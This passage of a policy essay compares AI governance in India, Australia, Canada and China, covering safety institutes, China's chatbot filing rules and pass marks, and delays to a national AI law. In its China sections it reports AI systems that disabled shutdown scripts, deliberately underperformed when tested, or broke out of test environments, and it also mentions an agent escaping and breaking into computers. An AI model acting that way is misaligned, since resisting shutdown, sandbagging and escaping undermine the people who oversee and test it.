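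The Indian government has more power over AI than the phrase "light touch" suggests. In February 2026 the ministry used its powers under the Information Technology Act of 2000 to require labels on AI-generated content and to cut the deadline for platforms to remove illegal material to three hours. These rules are binding, and Parliament didn't have to vote on them. Section 69A of the same Act lets the government block online services for reasons such as national security and public order. It blocked TikTok this way in 2020 and could presumably block a chatbot.

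India's ministers could probably take a dangerous AI service offline faster than British ministers could. The Indian ministers wouldn't need a test result from the institute. Orders under section 69A are normally confidential, which makes them hard to challenge or even to find out about. But existing law doesn't give India a way to learn about a danger early, because developers have no general duty to show the institute a model before release.

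### Is a voluntary institute just self-regulation?

Sriya Sridhar, a legal academic in Chennai, made the main objection to India's institute before it existed. In *AI Safety Institutes Crop Up Around the World* (2024), she argued that letting companies choose whether to follow an institute's standards amounts to self-regulation. Companies aren't accountable to the public, so leaving the choice to them also takes it away from democratic debate. She pointed to India's light-touch approach to data protection, which had not prevented repeated leaks of personal data. She concluded that institutes are useful when they support a regulator with real powers, as the EU's testers do, and that India had no such regulator for AI.

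An institute without an AI law behind it is not quite the same as industry self-regulation, because an outside body assesses the company's work and can publish results that embarrass it. This requires good testers, access to the model and the freedom to publish. AISI has most of these, but the Canadian, Australian and Indian institutes have much less money to secure them.

The usual reply is that governments need expertise before they can write sound rules. Two of the failures support this. Canada's ministers wrote a bill that didn't specify which systems it covered, and India's issued a permission rule that lasted two weeks. The Medicare breach also offers some support. Australia's 2024 guardrails mostly addressed AI in settings such as hiring and health care. OpenAI's agent was an internal system that had not been released in Australia, so a law modelled on those guardrails might not have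 applied to it. Legislators who wait until 2027 can at least write a law that covers such systems.

I find the reply much weaker as an account of what the institutes did with the time.

Australia's government learned what an escaped agent can do from an OpenAI email. It had proposed a duty to report such incidents before the institute heard about this one. Drafting that duty required little scientific expertise, and a law requiring companies to tell the government quickly when an AI system breaks into somebody's computers would have been as easy to write in 2024 as in 2026. Expertise matters more for deciding which models to cover and what counts as failing a test, and legislators can leave those details to delegated rules.

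The three countries also differ in whether an institute took the place of a law. In Canada it didn't, since the bill died for other reasons, although having an institute may have made it easier to go without a new bill. India's government would probably have rejected a general AI law even without an institute. Australia's institute came closest to replacing a law. Ministers announced it days before a plan that left out the guardrails, and for most of the following year the institute was their main answer to questions about advanced AI.

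Yet the same institute is now due to do the testing under Australia's planned law. When Albanese decided to legislate, he already had a body to give the work to, though it was small and new. Canada's institute could take on a similar role if Parliament gives the promised regulator powers over frontier models. India's would first need a permanent team of testers, because a regulator facing a court challenge could hardly rely on university testers who might change with each year's grants.

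## China: ministries write the rules and institutes advise

China doesn't have a general AI law either, but it has had binding AI rules for longer than most countries. Since August 2023, a company has had to assess a chatbot and file it with the internet regulator, which can reject it, before offering it to the Chinese public. The regulator and several ministries wrote these rules, and the body that China presents abroad as its safety institute has no part in enforcing them.

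### The legislature, the cabinet and the internet regulator

Lower-level congresses choose the nearly 3,000 deputies of China's legislature, the National People's Congress (NPC). The deputies meet for about a week each March, so a Standing Committee of about 170 members passes most laws. The State Council, China's cabinet, can issue regulations under those laws. Its ministries issue more detailed departmental rules, which bind companies but rank below the State Council's regulations. CMS's *AI laws and regulation in China*, a law firm's guide, describes the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which polices the internet, as the lead authority on AI, while the industry ministry handles technical standards and the science ministry handles ethics.

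The Communist Party directs all of these bodies. The CAC doubles as the office of a party commission that Xi Jinping chairs, which gives it more weight than most regulators have. Departmental rules appeal to China's leaders because officials can write and revise them quickly. A British government might make rules without Parliament to avoid losing a vote, but China's leaders are unlikely to lose one. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, the CAC published draft rules on generative AI the following April, and the final version took effect on 15 August 2023. The EU's AI Act took more than three years from proposal to adoption.

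### Filing a chatbot

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and six other central government bodies issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. According to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China*, these were the country's first rules specifically for generative AI.

1. The company checks whether the Measures apply. They cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. A laboratory that only studies a model, or a company that only uses one internally, is exempt.
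2. It tests its training data and the model's answers, or hires an outside firm to do so.
3. It sends the results to the CAC's office in Zhejiang province, along with its list of blocked keywords and its test questions.
4. Provincial officials put their own questions to the model. If they don't like the answers, the company has to fix the model and try again.
5. The national CAC makes the final decision. If it accepts the filing, the chatbot goes on a public list and the company must display the filing number in the product.

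A company that builds its chatbot on somebody else's filed model usually has only to register with the local office, which is quicker.

If the chatbot produces illegal content after the launch, the company must stop the output, retrain the model and report to the authorities. Officials can inspect the service and ask where the training data came from and how the algorithm works, and the company must cooperate. They can also order the company to suspend the service, or have a foreign service blocked if it breaks the rules.

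In China, as in most countries, companies do most of the testing, but officials repeat some of it and can block a launch if the results are bad. AISI probably has better testers than a Chinese provincial office, but it cannot block a launch.

### The pass marks

The technical standard for these tests was originally *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), from TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity. A national standard with the same purpose replaced it in November 2025. The 2024 document sets a failing score, which Schwab and colleagues found missing almost everywhere else.

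| What the testers check | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| Answers to test questions | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | No more than 5% refused |

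A model can therefore give up to 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000 and still pass. TC260 included the last row because a chatbot that refused every question about politics would be safe but useless. It wanted models to answer ordinary questions about subjects such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups.

"Unacceptable" covers 31 risks in five groups. The first group is content that violates "core socialist values", such as incitement to overthrow the state or damage to the country's image. The others cover discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violations of people's rights, and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine. TC260 also told companies to pay attention to models that might deceive people or copy themselves, and to the risk of someone using a model to make malware or a biological weapon. It set no test questions or pass mark for any of these.

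### A filing that works like a licence

The Measures require companies to file but don't mention approval. In practice, the CAC can keep a service off the market by not accepting its filing. By the end of 2024 it had accepted 302 services, so the system doesn't stop companies from launching chatbots, but it can delay them. Yicai, a Chinese business news outlet, listed Apple Intelligence among the services newly filed in Shanghai in July 2026, while American iPhone users had had it since October 2024. Apple also had to find Chinese partners, so the filing explains only part of the delay.

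The filing requirement may conflict with the Administrative Licensing Law of 2003. Under that law, a ministry's rule can't create a licence, and a filing that a company needs before launch looks a lot like one. A company could in theory challenge the requirement in court, but it would be suing the regulator whose acceptance it needs for its next model. Zhi Zhenfeng, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, wants the state to move the rules on filing and assessment into higher-level law to give them more authority. China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026) carried the proposal in English. Yicai reported in September that the NPC's Standing Committee is also studying a law on how the state reviews rules that rank below statutes.

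### A safety institute for foreign audiences

The China AI Safety and Development Association launched in February 2025, around the time of the Paris AI summit. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, calls it China's "self-described counterpart" to the British and American institutes. Its Chinese name means "network", a more accurate description. Tsinghua University in Beijing provides its address, phone number and many of its leading staff, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*. Other members include the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry.

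AI Frontiers attributes the coalition to political pragmatism. Several strong institutions already worked on AI safety, and choosing one as the national institute would have annoyed the rest.

The association's main job seems to be working with foreign institutes. It described itself as "representing China in dialogue and collaboration" with them, and its first website was only in English, as DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* noted. Because China doesn't belong to the international network of institutes, the association gives foreign researchers a useful contact for comparing test methods. One of its workshops, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, drew more than 70 people, including delegates from Britain, the United States, India and South Korea, according to Tsinghua University.

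Governments have kept the most sensitive discussions for themselves. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) reports that after Xi visited Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. If a Chinese AI agent hacked an American hospital, officials would presumably use that channel rather than go through the association.

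At home, the association plans to research how to evaluate frontier models and to work on safety standards. Its members do the testing in their own laboratories, mainly in Shanghai and at CAICT. The association has no statute, and it can't reject a filing or require a company to hand over a model or withdraw a product. But some of its people have influence through other posts. Xue Lan of Tsinghua, for example, chairs a national committee of experts on AI governance.

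### The general AI law

The State Council's plans for 2023 and 2024 listed a draft AI law to submit to the legislature. The 2025 plan no longer did. Official language then warmed up again during 2026, without producing a published bill:

- In March the head of the Standing Committee promised to step up research on AI legislation (MLex's *China's top legislature flags AI law research* (2026)).
- In May the State Council said it would speed up a comprehensive law on the "healthy development" of AI. The Standing Committee put the subject in its preparatory category, which means that drafters should get to work and members will consider a bill if circumstances allow (Legal Daily's *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法，专家建议* (2026)).
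- In July and again in November the state planning commission promised faster work. China still had no dedicated national AI statute, as Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) pointed out.

On 6 November the Standing Committee passed laws on cross-border corruption and Antarctica, among others. Its only vote specifically on AI ratified the agreement setting up the World AI Cooperation Organization, an international body that China proposed (Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026)).

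Legal scholars have written several model laws, which have no legal force. One group added protection for whistleblowers to its draft in 2025, according to AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the Beijing organisation Concordia AI. Another group, at Nanjing University, has since published the third model law.

In Legal Daily, Zhi defended the delay by arguing that AI in a hospital and AI in a factory raise different problems, so a single law written too early would end up as a list of vague principles. He argued that legislators can learn what works from narrower rules and court cases. This argument is fair for products but weaker for frontier models, because the same model may be used in the hospital, the factory and the developer's own research. A rule that starts when a company offers a service to the public doesn't cover the developer's research.

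The legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law to add a clause on AI, which has been in force since 1 January 2026. The clause commits the state to supporting AI research and computing infrastructure, improving ethical norms and strengthening the monitoring of risks. Zhi called it a solid legal basis for making AI reliable and controllable. AI Safety in China found that it added no new legal requirements. Both can be true, since ministries can cite the clause when they write new rules, but it doesn't require companies to do anything.

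### Rules on companions, guidance on agents

The clearest new binding rules of 2026 deal with AI companions. They include a ban on virtual partners for minors and a requirement for parental consent for children under 14, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. Before the rules took effect on 15 July, ByteDance and Alibaba moved to disable customised humanlike agents in their chatbots, Chen (2026) reports in *Are we human?*.

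In May, the CAC and other departments issued guidelines on agents that act on their own. Under the guidelines, developers should improve how they detect, block and recover from an agent's improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say over its decisions. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a risk, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). A national standard on digital identities for agents followed in June (Cao (2026), *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard*).

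The fullest official account of frontier risks is TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), published on 14 September. It describes models that disabled a shutdown script to continue a task, deliberately did worse when they noticed a test, or broke out of a test environment into real systems. TC260 also warned that AI which improves itself might develop faster than people can foresee or control. It was even-handed about open models, an area where Chinese companies lead. It said that outsiders find it hard to audit a closed model's safeguards, but that users can remove the safeguards from an open model.

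The framework isn't mandatory law, but regulators can use it as a yardstick, as Wen Yuheng, a law professor in Beijing, explained in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). It probably has more force than a similar guide in Japan, because a Chinese company that ignored it would soon need the CAC to accept another filing.

Twenty organisations, including Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent, signed a self-discipline pact on AI agents in November. CAICT, a ministry institute that belongs to the safety association, led the pact. Its eight measures include security defences and user protection, but also faster adoption of agents in industry (ChinaTechNews, *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact*, 2026).

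### How much do experts influence the rules?

Outside researchers disagree about how much experts influence China's AI policy. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, treated the previous version of the AI Safety Governance Framework as evidence that experts who worry about loss of control were shaping official documents. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argued that academic debate has little effect on policy and that the CAC gets what it wants through TC260.

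The list of drafters fits both views. TC260 organised research institutes and companies to write version 3.0 under the CAC's guidance, and the first two bodies named were a state institute for cyberspace studies and the CAC's technical support centre (Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026)). Experts evidently get their concerns into the text when the regulator invites them to help write it. Scholars who drafted model AI laws on their own initiative have had less effect so far. Officials don't publish the advice they reject, so outsiders can't measure experts' influence much more precisely than this.

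### Dangerous abilities or forbidden content?

The other dispute is about what the tests are for. Legal scholars Zou and Zhang found that the 2023 Measures concentrate on the safety of information content. The pass marks support this finding, as does enforcement, which intensified in 2026 mainly around the labelling of AI-generated content (China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026)). Chen (2026) reports in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that even a new state-led safety benchmark was aimed at data leaks and hallucinations.

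The Hangzhou company's model might pass the filing even if it could also find flaws in the software that runs power stations, because nobody would have tested it for that ability. In August 2026 Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got past the limits of a test environment at AISI in London, The Straits Times reported. The published filing tests don't check for that kind of behaviour.

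In China, the Shanghai AI Laboratory studies frontier risks, and Concordia AI runs its own monitoring of leading models. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* lists its May 2026 finding that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. AISI works on much the same subjects in Britain, and in both countries the people who study them can't stop a model's release.

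The CAC could add a hacking test or a human uplift test to the filing process by revising a technical standard, without a vote in the legislature. The process would still cover only models that companies want to offer to the Chinese public. Covering a model that a developer kept for its own research would require a new rule.
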